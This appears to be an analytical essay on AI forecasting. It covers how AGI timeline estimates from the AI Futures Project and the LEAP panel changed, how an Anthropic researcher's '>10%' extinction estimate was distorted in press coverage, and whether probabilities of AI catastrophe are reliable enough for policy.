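The forecasters have published in unusual detail how their views changed. The table gives their median forecasts for AGI, which they now define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The first five rows come from the AI Futures Project's January 2026 record. The last row subtracts the shift of about a year and a half reported in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

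| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Lifland's and Kokotajlo's forecasts were 11 years apart when they began the project and three years apart when they published it. Lifland attributes some of his movement to evidence, such as AI's scores on research tasks, but he thinks one change, from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024, came at least partly from "spending a bunch of time around people with shorter timelines". Kokotajlo moved from 2027 to 2028 mainly because Lifland's modelling had persuaded him, so their forecasts are not independent. In the AI Futures Project's notes on its later model, Lifland wrote that, apart from the explicit parameters, their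 biggest remaining difference about when AI will automate coding was probably "a pure vibes-level difference".

In January 2026 several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast for AI's possible destruction of humanity. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* contrasted 2027 with new dates in the early 2030s for autonomous coding and 2034 for superintelligence. The AI Futures Project complained that such reports compared an old most likely year with a new median, and mistook output based on Lifland's assumptions for Kokotajlo's view. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved by less than three years. The group accepted some responsibility because it had not displayed its old medians or new most likely years very prominently.

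Three months later, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030. This milestone is the point at which an AI company would sooner lay off its human programmers than stop using AI to program. METR's new measurements were the main reason for the change. Kokotajlo now thought the time horizon was doubling every four months instead of every five and a half. He also cut the 80% horizon he required from three years to one, because a new Claude model had impressed him.

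METR's numbers point to mid-2028 only if progress accelerates. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel that April, the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours takes 10.4 more doublings, which would finish in the autumn of 2029 at four months each. The measurements also depend on which tasks METR chooses. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts a 50% time horizon of years to decades at the end of 2026 on programming tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. On the same tasks, the horizon for 90% reliability would be more like hours or days.

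For its summer 2026 update, the AI Futures Project therefore relied less on METR. Its preferred method now starts from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the forecasters assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is 2, that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log2(19), or about 4.2, doublings. At five months each, that is about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in spring 2028.

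But estimates of the current uplift vary widely. Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4 in a survey, while a METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low. With the other two numbers unchanged, an uplift of 4 gives a forecast of autumn 2027, and an uplift of 1.04 gives spring 2030.

The group also tried a third method, based on AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave nearly the same date, which struck Kokotajlo and made him somewhat more confident. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had chosen the inputs. The forecasters admit that they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results before choosing the inputs.

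The same update changed what the dates mean. Until then the group had not made clear whether its forecasts allowed for efforts to slow AI down, and its members had been making different assumptions. All its dates now assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Such dates may be more useful to a government deciding whether to slow AI down, but they aren't predictions of when AGI will arrive. *AI 2040*, the group's July 2026 proposal, calls for delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios. That year is a goal, so anyone who compares the title with *AI 2027* may wrongly conclude that the group has pushed its forecast back by 13 years.

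### Questions that someone can settle

A forecasting platform has to specify exactly what would count as an answer. Metaculus, where members of the public forecast thousands of events, has long had a question about whether machines will reach parity with human intelligence by 2040. Its rules define parity by a two-hour exam in which a machine competes against three graduate students, one each in physics, mathematics and computer science, on questions that the examiners design to favour the humans. The machine wins if it outscores at least two of the students.

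When people want a question they can settle, its author tends to replace a broad ability with a narrow test whose rules a moderator can apply. Machines usually pass the test before they have the broad ability, and one might pass long before it could run a company or manage a year-long project. The forecast date is then earlier, even though no forecaster has changed an opinion.

Forecasters may answer a broader question than the one asked. In 2018 Kokotajlo gave parity by 2040 a 30% chance on Metaculus. The AI Futures Project notes that he was thinking roughly of AI that matches top experts at almost everything, and that AI could pass the exam that decides the question sooner. If other members did the same, the platform's combined forecast mixes answers to two questions.

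The Forecasting Research Institute handled the problem differently in its April and May 2026 survey of LEAP, its expert panel. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. No one could easily test all of that, so panelists forecast whether more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists. This keeps the definition broad, but panelists are then forecasting their colleagues' opinions, and a divided panel could delay the answer for years after a system met the definition.

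The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100 and, if it did, a median year of 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median of 2047. Because these median years assume that AGI arrives before 2100, they are earlier than the years in which it becomes more likely than not. The experts' figures imply only a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). Their 75% point, on the same assumption, was 2065, which implies a 60% chance by then, so the overall chance passes 50% in the late 2050s. A headline that said "experts expect AGI by 2050" would give a date most of a decade too early.

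### Where the forecasts stood in 2026

| Forecaster | Event | Median | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Automated coder | mid-2028 | April 2026 |
| Lifland | Automated coder | mid-2030 | April 2026 |
| FutureSearch | Superhuman coder | 2031 | April 2026 |
| LEAP superforecasters | Panel agrees AGI exists, if it does so before 2100 | 2047 | April–May 2026 |
| LEAP experts | Panel agrees AGI exists, if it does so before 2100 | 2050 | April–May 2026 |

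The summer update moved the first two dates slightly earlier. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) attributes the company's own change, from 2032 to 2031, mostly to how many events in the story now had real counterparts, such as an AI company withholding a model because it was so good at hacking.

Automated coding should come before AGI, but that explains little of the gap between the groups. Kokotajlo's median for AGI itself was about mid-2029, some 20 years before the LEAP experts' date. His definition is stricter than theirs in one way, since it requires AI to match the top experts, not just beat nine in ten professionals. LEAP's conditions about price, public release and agreement could add a few years. The rest seems to be disagreement about how fast AI will improve and whether it will speed up its own development.

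LEAP's near-term forecasts suggest that its experts expect too little progress. The median expert thought AI would reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster said 2028. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Getting from there to eight hours takes less than one and a half doublings, or under six months at the recent pace. Progress would have to slow sharply for the experts' date to be right.

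A forecast from an earlier LEAP survey was proved wrong sooner. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant solving five, and a reader pointed out that earlier models had together already solved three. The forecast was clearly wrong, but the result was less surprising than reaching the 2030 figure five years early would suggest.

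### Does demand favour early dates?

An early date makes a better headline than a late one and gives legislators more reason to act. AI companies may also benefit, because investors pay for products that are coming soon. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* finds it unclear how likely Anthropic considers its prediction, since some of the company's statements suggest a probability above 50% and others don't. The post expects the prediction to be clearly wrong by the middle of 2027. A company that leaves out the probability gets the attention that comes with an early date and can still say later that it was never certain.

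Forecasts of AI progress seem to have been too late more often than too early, which is the opposite of what we would expect if demand were pulling them forward. Both groups in FRI's 2022 tournament underestimated AI's progress on standard tests, and LEAP's experts have since done the same. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that forecasters had overestimated progress, though not by enough to justify changing their views much. *AI 2027* was also too fast, but not by a wide margin. The AI Futures Project, which had every reason to defend its own scenario, calculates that events have moved at 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

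Kokotajlo and Lifland also moved their dates later throughout 2025, when their story was at its most famous and a later date was bound to embarrass them. If they had been supplying early dates to meet demand, they would have been slower to revise them. Selection is a more plausible influence than demand. Someone who expects AGI in 2060 is unlikely to leave a job to write about 2027, and Lifland's remark about the people around him suggests that working with people who expect AGI soon can shift a forecast by years.

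Readers who suspect this may want to add a few years to any date from people who work on AI risk. Lifland used to do so. In 2021 he assumed that people in AI safety were biased or selected towards early dates, and his own median was 2060. A year later, after AI's scores in mathematics had risen much faster than he expected, he wrote that he had "badly underestimated" its progress and moved his median ten years earlier.

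## Which estimates get cited, and do officials use them?

One of the most widely repeated estimates of AI risk in 2026 began as a reply on social media. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* quotes his warning that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct. He estimated the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade" and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for keeping superintelligent AI in line with human intentions.

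The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* describes Hubinger as giving the odds "on the record and unprompted". If so, demand from journalists can't explain why he made the estimate, though it may explain what happened to it afterwards.

A percentage wasn't necessary for the story to spread. The Associated Press article *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reported that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and covered his warning without mentioning Hubinger's figure. But the warning became "vastly more explosive" once Hubinger backed it, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Hubinger's reply added a number, a senior employee's authority and an admission that the company had no plan, so it is hard to tell how much the number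 contributed.

### How the 10% changed as it spread

Reporters generally kept the 10% and changed the words around it. The headline of Maxwell (2026), *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, dropped "more than", which turned a lower limit into a point estimate. The article's summary added "without proper safeguards", a condition not in Hubinger's post.

Reports were even less consistent about the deadline. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) left it out of its headline. KFBK News Radio's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could 'Kill All Humans' Soon* (2026), an item tagged as AI-assisted, replaced both the number and the date in its headline with "soon". The News International's *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) gave the period as both "within the decade" and "within the next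 decade" within a few lines. The first phrase could easily mean by 2030, while the second means by 2036.

Some reports also misdescribed the speaker. Briefly's *Shut It Down* (2026) called Hubinger a former employee, apparently confusing him with Coxon. The error matters considerably, because it is more surprising to hear that a company has no plan from its serving head of alignment science than from someone who has just left.

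The newsletter that moved Hubinger's deadline to 2030 may have made a similar mistake. Hubinger had given a probability of more than 10% for a period ending in 2036, while Coxon had named the end of the decade without giving a probability. Anyone who remembered both posts as one warning would get "more than 10% by 2030", which neither man had written. Headlines made this easier. *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) correctly linked that year to Coxon and appeared six days before the newsletter. Shendruk doesn't say where the 2030 date came from, so this explanation is only plausible.

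The change of date roughly halves the period covered. If the danger were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would imply about a 4.4% chance by the end of 2030. But Hubinger probably doesn't think the danger is the same every year. According to ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026), which relays a BBC report, he considered the risk from existing models low and was worried about AI that might soon improve itself. Someone who expects most of the danger to come later would put the chance by 2030 below 4.4%, so the newsletter's version may considerably exaggerate his view.

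### Critics, and a few defenders

Shendruk was trying to discredit the figure, which she called "a hunch with a percent sign". She argued that an expert's p(doom) is backed only by the expert's reputation, and that talk of extinction distracts people from harm AI is already causing, such as fraud with faked videos. As evidence against the forecasters, she quoted AI Impacts' own statement that its respondents showed signs of inaccuracy. She also cited FRI's 2022 tournament, and her chart gave each group's median, but her text gave only the highest, 4.75% from general experts on existential risk. The superforecasters' 0.38% would have supported her argument at least as well, because it shows how little the groups agreed.

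Gold (2026), a software engineer, complains in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that journalists and other non-technical people take "10%" from a head of alignment science to be an ordinary expert estimate. During the COVID pandemic, epidemiologists could draw on earlier outbreaks and well-tested biological mechanisms, but AI researchers have nothing comparable for extinction. Gold is happy for them to warn the public and explain how things could go wrong, as long as they leave out the percentage.

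Paul Christiano's statement that week is an example of a warning without a number. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that he saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". People who cite this can't drop a decimal point or a "more than", because it has neither. But "meaningful" could mean 2% or 40%, and "very near term" could mean one year or five, so readers will supply their own numbers, perhaps without noticing.

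In 2023, Christiano published separate probabilities for several bad outcomes because people kept misquoting him. He warned that the figures were imprecise and that he might say 50% one day and 33% or 66% on another. The list is more accurate than a single p(doom), but its many definitions and caveats make it much harder to fit in a headline.

Geoffrey Hinton's estimates have lost their caveats in the same way. He told the BBC that a figure of 10% was "not unreasonable" but that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate", according to Harford. Axios cited Hinton's 10–20% as support for Hubinger without any caveat. Scribner, in another Axios article the same day, did include Hinton's remark about wild guesses.

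Harford doubts that a "ritual exchange" of p(doom) estimates is a good way to begin serious conversations about regulating AI, protecting jobs and preventing disasters. He doesn't reject all forecasts, though, and reports that AI forecasters in a project involving Philip Tetlock gave less than a 0.5% chance that AI would kill about a billion people by 2030, and less than 5% by 2050. Hubinger's estimate of the chance that AI will kill everyone is at least twice as high as their 2050 forecast, even though it is for a worse outcome and allows 14 fewer years. The project's forecasts have a stated outcome and deadline, but they played a much smaller part in the September story.

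Axios reports that people widely saw Hubinger's post as either a terrible public relations mistake or deliberate fear marketing. The post came weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon responded to the marketing charge by saying he had nothing to gain from "juicing up" the company's valuation, because he had left two months before his shares would have vested. Hubinger stayed at the company, so he can't make that argument. Still, announcing that your employer has no plan to control its future products seems unlikely to attract investors.

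Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, thinks estimates like the one in Hubinger's post are useless, and he considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing. But in Interconnects' *One resignation turned the embers*, he gives Hubinger credit for writing "kill all humans", since people who talk about existential risk often mean very different things. Axios partly defends the number, saying that a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand inside an AI company for enormous uncertainty about a new technology. It adds that people outside hear the number as they would hear an aircraft maker announce a one-in-ten chance that its next generation of planes will end in catastrophe.

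### Whose estimates get repeated

Axios cited four people's estimates in its account of the episode: Hubinger's "over 10%", Hinton's 10–20%, Elon Musk's "as high as 20%" and Dario Amodei's 25%. All four reach at least 10%. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, depending on the question. Four researchers drawn at random from that survey would all have given at least 10% only 2–7% of the time (0.38^4 to 0.51^4).

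Axios was arguing that influential people shared Hubinger's concern, so it had good reason to quote influential people who did. The calculation shows that well-known people who worry about AI are a poor sample of the profession, but not that anyone tried to hide the low estimates. The four figures also describe different outcomes, as Amodei's was the chance of things going "really, really badly".

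Some people are missing from these lists because they won't give a number. *Varieties of doom* describes a decision to politely decline requests for anything others could interpret as a p(doom), at least until there was a chance to explain the several things "doom" might mean. Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic, said publicly only that AI doom was "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", Scribner reports. Careful people and dismissive people both have reasons to refuse, so a table of percentages will tend to show those who are comfortable giving one. This happens even if reporters don't prefer high numbers, as long as they prefer sources who give a number.

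No one seems to have systematically counted which AI risk estimates newspapers, hearings or bills cite, so the evidence for selective citation consists of examples like these. A count would be fairly easy to do for AI Impacts' survey, by collecting every mention of the 2023 results and recording whether the writer used the 5% median, the higher mean, or the share of researchers who gave at least 10%. If campaigners for regulation mostly cited that share and their opponents mostly cited the median, that would be much stronger evidence of selective citation than another misquoted headline.

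### When a share became a probability

Careful researchers can also change the meaning of a number when they report it. In 2025 FRI asked its expert panel, LEAP, about three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, compresses years of research into days and outcompetes any human software engineer. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant. FRI announced that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

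But as Bouchard (2025) pointed out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, FRI had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for what had happened. The answers are predicted vote shares, not the chances of each scenario. A forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win, and nobody can work out the second number from the first alone.

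titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows how far apart the two can be. Let p be an expert's probability of rapid progress, a the share of the panel that would recognise it as rapid if it happened, and b the share that would call progress rapid even if it hadn't been. The expected share is

s = pa + (1 − p)b.

Suppose an expert believes p is 23%, a is 90% and b is 20%. The expected share is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%, so the expert should have given an answer well above 23%. Conversely, with the same values of a and b, an answer of 23% would mean that p was only about 4%. The answer equals p if the expert expects the whole panel to agree and be right (a = 100%, b = 0), but otherwise only by coincidence.

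The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. FRI scores this question by squared error, so the expert in the example, who gives rapid progress a 23% chance, would do best to answer 36%, the expected share. If FRI used absolute error, the same expert would do best to answer 20%, the share in the more likely case.

Probably few panelists did any of this. The question took up three and a half pages, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and one superforecaster later admitted misreading it. Some respondents probably gave their own probability of rapid progress, which is what FRI first reported, while others probably predicted the vote. Nobody can now separate the two kinds of answer, so no calculation can correct the 23%.

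One of the report's authors at first agreed only to add that each scenario was the "best matching" of the three, and defended calling the results probabilities. Bouchard raised the deeper problem on 20 November 2025 without success, then passed the argument to titotal, who discussed it with the team. By 2 December FRI had corrected its report and its online announcement. Both now state that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say the world most closely matches the rapid scenario. The correction was quick and open, and Bouchard thanked the institute for it. But an automatically generated summary in the comments below the corrected announcement still gives "a 23% chance".

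FRI had chosen the awkward question because it wanted something it could score. In 2030 people may disagree about whether progress has been rapid, but FRI can count the panel's votes. Ezra Karger of FRI also told titotal that a stubborn expert may call progress rapid whatever happens, but that expert's prediction of what colleagues will say is still useful. titotal accepted these as defensible reasons for some of the questions. But most readers wanted the experts' own probability, and FRI could have asked for that directly and added a scored question.

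The demand for accountable forecasts clearly changed the form of this estimate. A different demand, for numbers that are easy to understand and repeat, then made the error likely, since "a 23% chance" is much simpler than a predicted share of a future panel. Karger thought the mistake had no large effect on the report's five main findings, and it concerned only one of 18 questions. But that question was one of the few about AI progress in general, and FRI's announcement had used the result twice.

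Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario assumed a great deal of progress, which might have pulled answers upward. The FRI author replied that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. Events have since favoured FRI on at least one part of it. In the slow scenario, AI rarely finds new and workable solutions to difficult problems, but in 2026 OpenAI produced a result on the Navier-Stokes equations of fluid flow that Interconnects calls a breakthrough. That result has no bearing on the scenario's household robots, which load dishwashers in some homes.

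### What official documents do with the numbers

Josh Rosenberg of FRI says that AI Impacts' survey is highly cited and that public citations of forecasting research inform some decisions. He also says FRI has targets for increasing its prominent citations, which it uses as one measure of its impact. Citations are a reasonable way to judge a research institute whose best work is confidential, but the targets give FRI a reason to produce findings that are easy to cite. Citations are also weak evidence of whether the person citing a number would have decided differently without it.

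Official publications often avoid giving a probability of catastrophe. The International AI Safety Report, written by a large group of experts and backed by about 30 governments, is AI's closest equivalent to the IPCC's climate assessments. Its first full edition, in January 2025, said that some experts considered a loss of control over AI implausible, some thought it likely, and others saw a modest risk that deserved attention because of its severity. The 2026 edition, as Scribner reports, said that present systems are not capable of causing humanity to lose control. It treated a plateau, steady improvement and sharp acceleration as all plausible for progress up to 2030. A government can plan for several scenarios without agreeing on how likely each one is, but it then needs another way to decide how much to spend on each.

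Officials can commit themselves to as much with words as with a number. In February 2024 a House of Lords committee concluded that existential risks from AI were "almost certain" not to appear within three years and "highly likely" not to appear within a decade. The committee thought that fears about such risks were exaggerated. But on the standard scale that British intelligence analysts use, "highly likely" means 80–90%. On that reading, the committee left a 10–20% chance of existential risks appearing within ten years, which is the same as Hinton's range and close to the estimate that caused such alarm when Hubinger gave it. The members probably had a much smaller chance in mind, and a requirement to write a percentage would have made them work out how small.

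California's SB 53 puts numbers on catastrophic harm but describes its likelihood in ordinary legal language. It defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A court can count the harm afterwards, but companies and courts would still have to argue about what counts as material. The law doesn't require anyone to defend a numerical probability.

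Some official citations are weaker than they look. The OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026) is an entry in its AI incident monitor about the Coxon episode. An AI system generated the text, and the page carries a notice that it should not be treated as the view of the OECD or its members. The summary omits Hubinger's percentage. Senator Bernie Sanders is a better example of political attention. Axios reported in September that he had proposed a ban on superintelligence and was gathering senators to hear about AI's "extraordinary dangers". He had already proposed the ban, so Hubinger's 10% can at most have given him another argument for it.

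### Do officials want percentages?

Officials sometimes give a p(doom) when an interviewer asks. In November 2023 the hosts of the New York Times podcast *Hard Fork* asked Lina Khan for hers. She was then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition and consumer protection law. She said she had to stay an optimist and offered about 15%. The AI experts in FRI's tournament had given 12% for a catastrophe by 2100, and Hubinger's "more than 10%" would later strike many readers as terrifying. Khan did not specify an outcome or deadline, so she may have meant something milder than either. There is no sign that she used the number in her work, which concerned mergers, fraud and market power.

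The executive director of the Swift Centre, which runs forecasting workshops for governments and companies, argues that ministers mostly don't want percentages. The director is a former senior policy adviser at the British Treasury, and led its economic and financial response to the war in Ukraine. In an essay for a prize on how forecasting could improve decisions, the director wrote that if an adviser puts a raw percentage into a paper for a cabinet minister, the minister's private office or a senior official will probably send it back as too technical. If the number does reach the minister, the minister may not know what to do with it.

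By this account, officials' greater difficulty comes earlier, because they often don't know which risks to look at. People who have built AI forecasting tools told the director that clients wanted help finding the right questions more than they wanted probabilities. The director still thinks numbers are useful inside a team. Two colleagues who both call an event "likely" may discover that their estimates are 40 percentage points apart, and discussing the gap can improve the advice even if the final paper contains no percentages.

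This is a first-hand account of how the British government works, but it is general and documents no case of a number being deleted. The director also has an interest in the matter, because the Swift Centre sells help with using forecasts. In the essay, the director complains that funders have spent tens of millions of dollars on platforms and research reports while such practical work struggled for money.

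The founder of Cultivate Labs, who has sold forecasting software since 2006, describes a similar pattern among more than 150 companies, agencies and think tanks. The founder says those that cancelled their contracts did so because too few employees took part or because managers ignored the results, never because the forecasts were inaccurate. Managers were especially likely to ignore a forecast when acting on it would have meant admitting a mistake or giving up some control. A software seller has an interest in blaming the customer's culture. But the founder also concludes that a 63% probability is more useful as part of a broader account of possible futures than on its own, which doesn't obviously help to sell the software.

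Rosenberg is more optimistic. He says that FRI has advised senior American national security officials and informed research at important US and British agencies. It has also given presentations to the Congressional Budget Office, the US government's centre for AI standards and Britain's science and technology department. Because the details are confidential, outsiders can't tell whether these officials changed any decisions as a result. FRI also depends on grants, and Rosenberg was defending its funding when he made these claims.

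In his experience, the forecasts that help decision-makers most are often conditional forecasts about policy, such as how far a particular safeguard would reduce the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks. He also says that typical forecasting platforms don't attract the kinds of experts policymakers usually rely on, and that the platforms' forecasts are hard to cite in a government report. FRI recruits such experts, so his argument partly promotes its work, but it is also a believable account of how officials choose evidence. A civil servant can defend citing a panel of professors more easily than citing anonymous forecasters with better records.

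The accounts conflict less than they appear to, because the Swift Centre's director is describing papers for ministers, while Rosenberg is mostly describing work with specialists in agencies and AI companies. A specialist could use a forecast to compare two safeguards and then send the minister a recommendation that leaves out the number. The forecast would have influenced the decision, but counting citations in public documents would miss it. Figures also get cited without influencing a decision, such as when someone adds a well-known estimate to a speech after deciding what to recommend.

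### What numbers do to decisions

Intelligence agencies have argued for decades about whether to express likelihood in numbers or words. In 1951 American analysts wrote that there was a "serious possibility" of a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, who helped produce the estimate, later asked his colleagues, who had all agreed to that wording, what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

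Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser tested the usual objection to replacing such phrases with percentages, which is that decision-makers will take the numbers too seriously and act rashly. In their experiments, published in 2017, national security professionals read about a proposed action whose chances of success were uncertain. Some received the probabilities as numbers and others in words. Those who saw numbers were less willing to support the risky action and more willing to wait for further information.

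This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, but it is harder to apply to AI because people disagree about which choice is the risky one. An official who sees releasing a powerful model as the gamble might become more cautious about releasing it, while one who sees halting a valuable industry as the gamble might become more cautious about regulation. The experiments also used hypothetical decisions and didn't test estimates as poorly supported as a p(doom).

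Friedman and colleagues found that when participants estimated probabilities themselves, those who had to give numbers were more overconfident than those who could use words. The effect was strongest among the least accurate participants. Demand for percentages may therefore harm the judgment of some people who make estimates, even if it helps those who read them.

Even people used to reading probabilities can find conflicting estimates unhelpful. Before the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound, President Obama's advisers put the chance that bin Laden was there at anywhere from below 50% to 95%. Obama told them it was a coin toss, and later complained that such probabilities had disguised the uncertainty instead of giving him more useful information. He still ordered the raid, having decided that even odds were good enough.

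## Are probabilities of AI catastrophe reliable enough for policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not rely on estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe, because forecasters lack direct evidence. Obama's advisers disagreed about how likely bin Laden was to be in the compound, but they could argue over evidence about a particular building. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to the forecasts as academic work, or to companies using them.

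In their view, a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by pointing to similar past events, using a theory that people have reason to trust, or showing a record of good forecasts. They think all three fail for human extinction from AI. They add that a government has to justify costly rules to the people who bear the cost, and can't do that with a number nobody can explain.

### No past cases and no tested theory

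An insurer's estimate of a driver's accident risk might change by 20% if the insurer used a different set of past accidents. The choice of this set, called a reference class, matters more in politics. Tetlock's example is Greece's possible exit from the euro in 2015, which a forecaster could have treated as a failed negotiation, a state leaving an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that no event has a single correct reference class. But they think the ones people propose for AI, such as animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with mass deaths, provide no information about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

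"Nothing" is probably too strong, since the fate of other species is at least relevant to what a more capable competitor might do. The bigger problem is that the comparisons lead to very different answers, and a forecaster who averages them still has to choose the weights.

A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that ended a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Researchers can then use physics and data from nuclear tests to work out how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. The closest equivalent for AI is estimating how much computation a very capable system would need from how much the brain uses. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions behind such estimates far shakier than those of the asteroid model. Even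 a correct forecast of when very capable AI will arrive would not establish whether people could control it.

The remaining basis for these estimates is personal judgment, which varies widely. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, a 48-fold range. The superforecasters' upper quartile was 1%. The participants' written reasons were mostly speculation that anyone could produce, such as the idea that an AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet because computers run faster in the cold.

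Better models would only partly fix the unreliability of these estimates. The philosopher Nick Bostrom advises forecasters to allow for the chance that their own analysis is wrong, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that no model can calculate the chance that the model itself is wrong, so a forecaster who takes Bostrom's advice will always have to add a guess. Carlsmith splits his argument into six premises, which makes the guesses easier to inspect, but the probability he assigns to each premise is still a guess.

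### Can a track record identify the better forecaster?

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that accuracy scores barely penalize forecasters who exaggerate very small probabilities. This matters if one forecaster puts the chance of extinction from AI at 1%, another puts it at one in a million, and an official trusts whichever has been more accurate on other questions.

Two forecasters, F and G, each predict a long series of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Both somehow know every true probability. F always announces it. G does too, except that G never goes below 1%. F is clearly the better forecaster, so how many forecasts must each of them make before there is a 95% chance that F has the better score? The answer is on the order of a hundred million under the logarithmic score and a trillion under the Brier score. (The logarithmic score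 is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, so a forecaster who gave it 90% scores −0.1 and one who gave it 1% scores −4.6.)

One reason these numbers are so large is that F and G rarely disagree, and when they do, G's score is only slightly worse. Their forecasts differ only when the true probability is below 1%, which is the case for one event in a hundred. If the true probability is 0.5% and G's forecast is 1%, G's expected Brier score is worse by (0.01 − 0.005)², or 0.000025. Averaged over all events, including the 99% on which they agree, G's disadvantage is about 0.0000003 per forecast under the Brier score and 0.000025 under the logarithmic score.

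The other reason is luck. A forecaster who correctly gives an event a 70% chance still gets a poor score three times in ten. The scores for single forecasts vary by roughly 0.3 in either direction, so the average of N forecasts varies by about 0.3/√N. F's advantage is detectable only when N is large enough to make this variation smaller than the advantage. Because of the square root, an advantage ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many forecasts.

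In general, if G never goes below ε, F's advantage shrinks in proportion to ε² under the logarithmic score and ε³ under the Brier score. The number of forecasts needed to detect that advantage therefore grows in proportion to 1/ε⁴ and 1/ε⁶, respectively. With ε = 0.01, 1/ε⁴ is 10^8 and 1/ε⁶ is 10^12.

| Forecasts needed to show that F is better | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor's rough figures | 10^8 | 10^12 |
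| With the constants they leave out | about 2 × 10^9 | about 2 × 10^12 |
| If F and G forecast the same events | roughly 10^5 | roughly 10^5 |

The last row shows how much the number of forecasts needed depends on assuming that F and G forecast different events. Most of the luck in their scores comes from ordinary events, to which both assign the same probabilities. If F and G forecast the same events, their scores on the ordinary ones are identical, and only their scores on rare events differ. Roughly 100,000 forecasts are then enough to tell them apart under either rule. Only about 1,000 of those concern events rarer than 1%, so a test made up entirely of such events would need about 1,000 questions.

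Large exaggerations are even easier to catch. If 300 independent events each have a 1% chance of happening, the chance that none happens is only about 5% (0.99^300). So if a forecaster gave each event a 1% chance and none happened, that would be evidence that the estimates were too high. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far when they call systematic overestimation of such risks "simply empirically undetectable", because a test designed to look for it could find it, even though ordinary scores would miss it.

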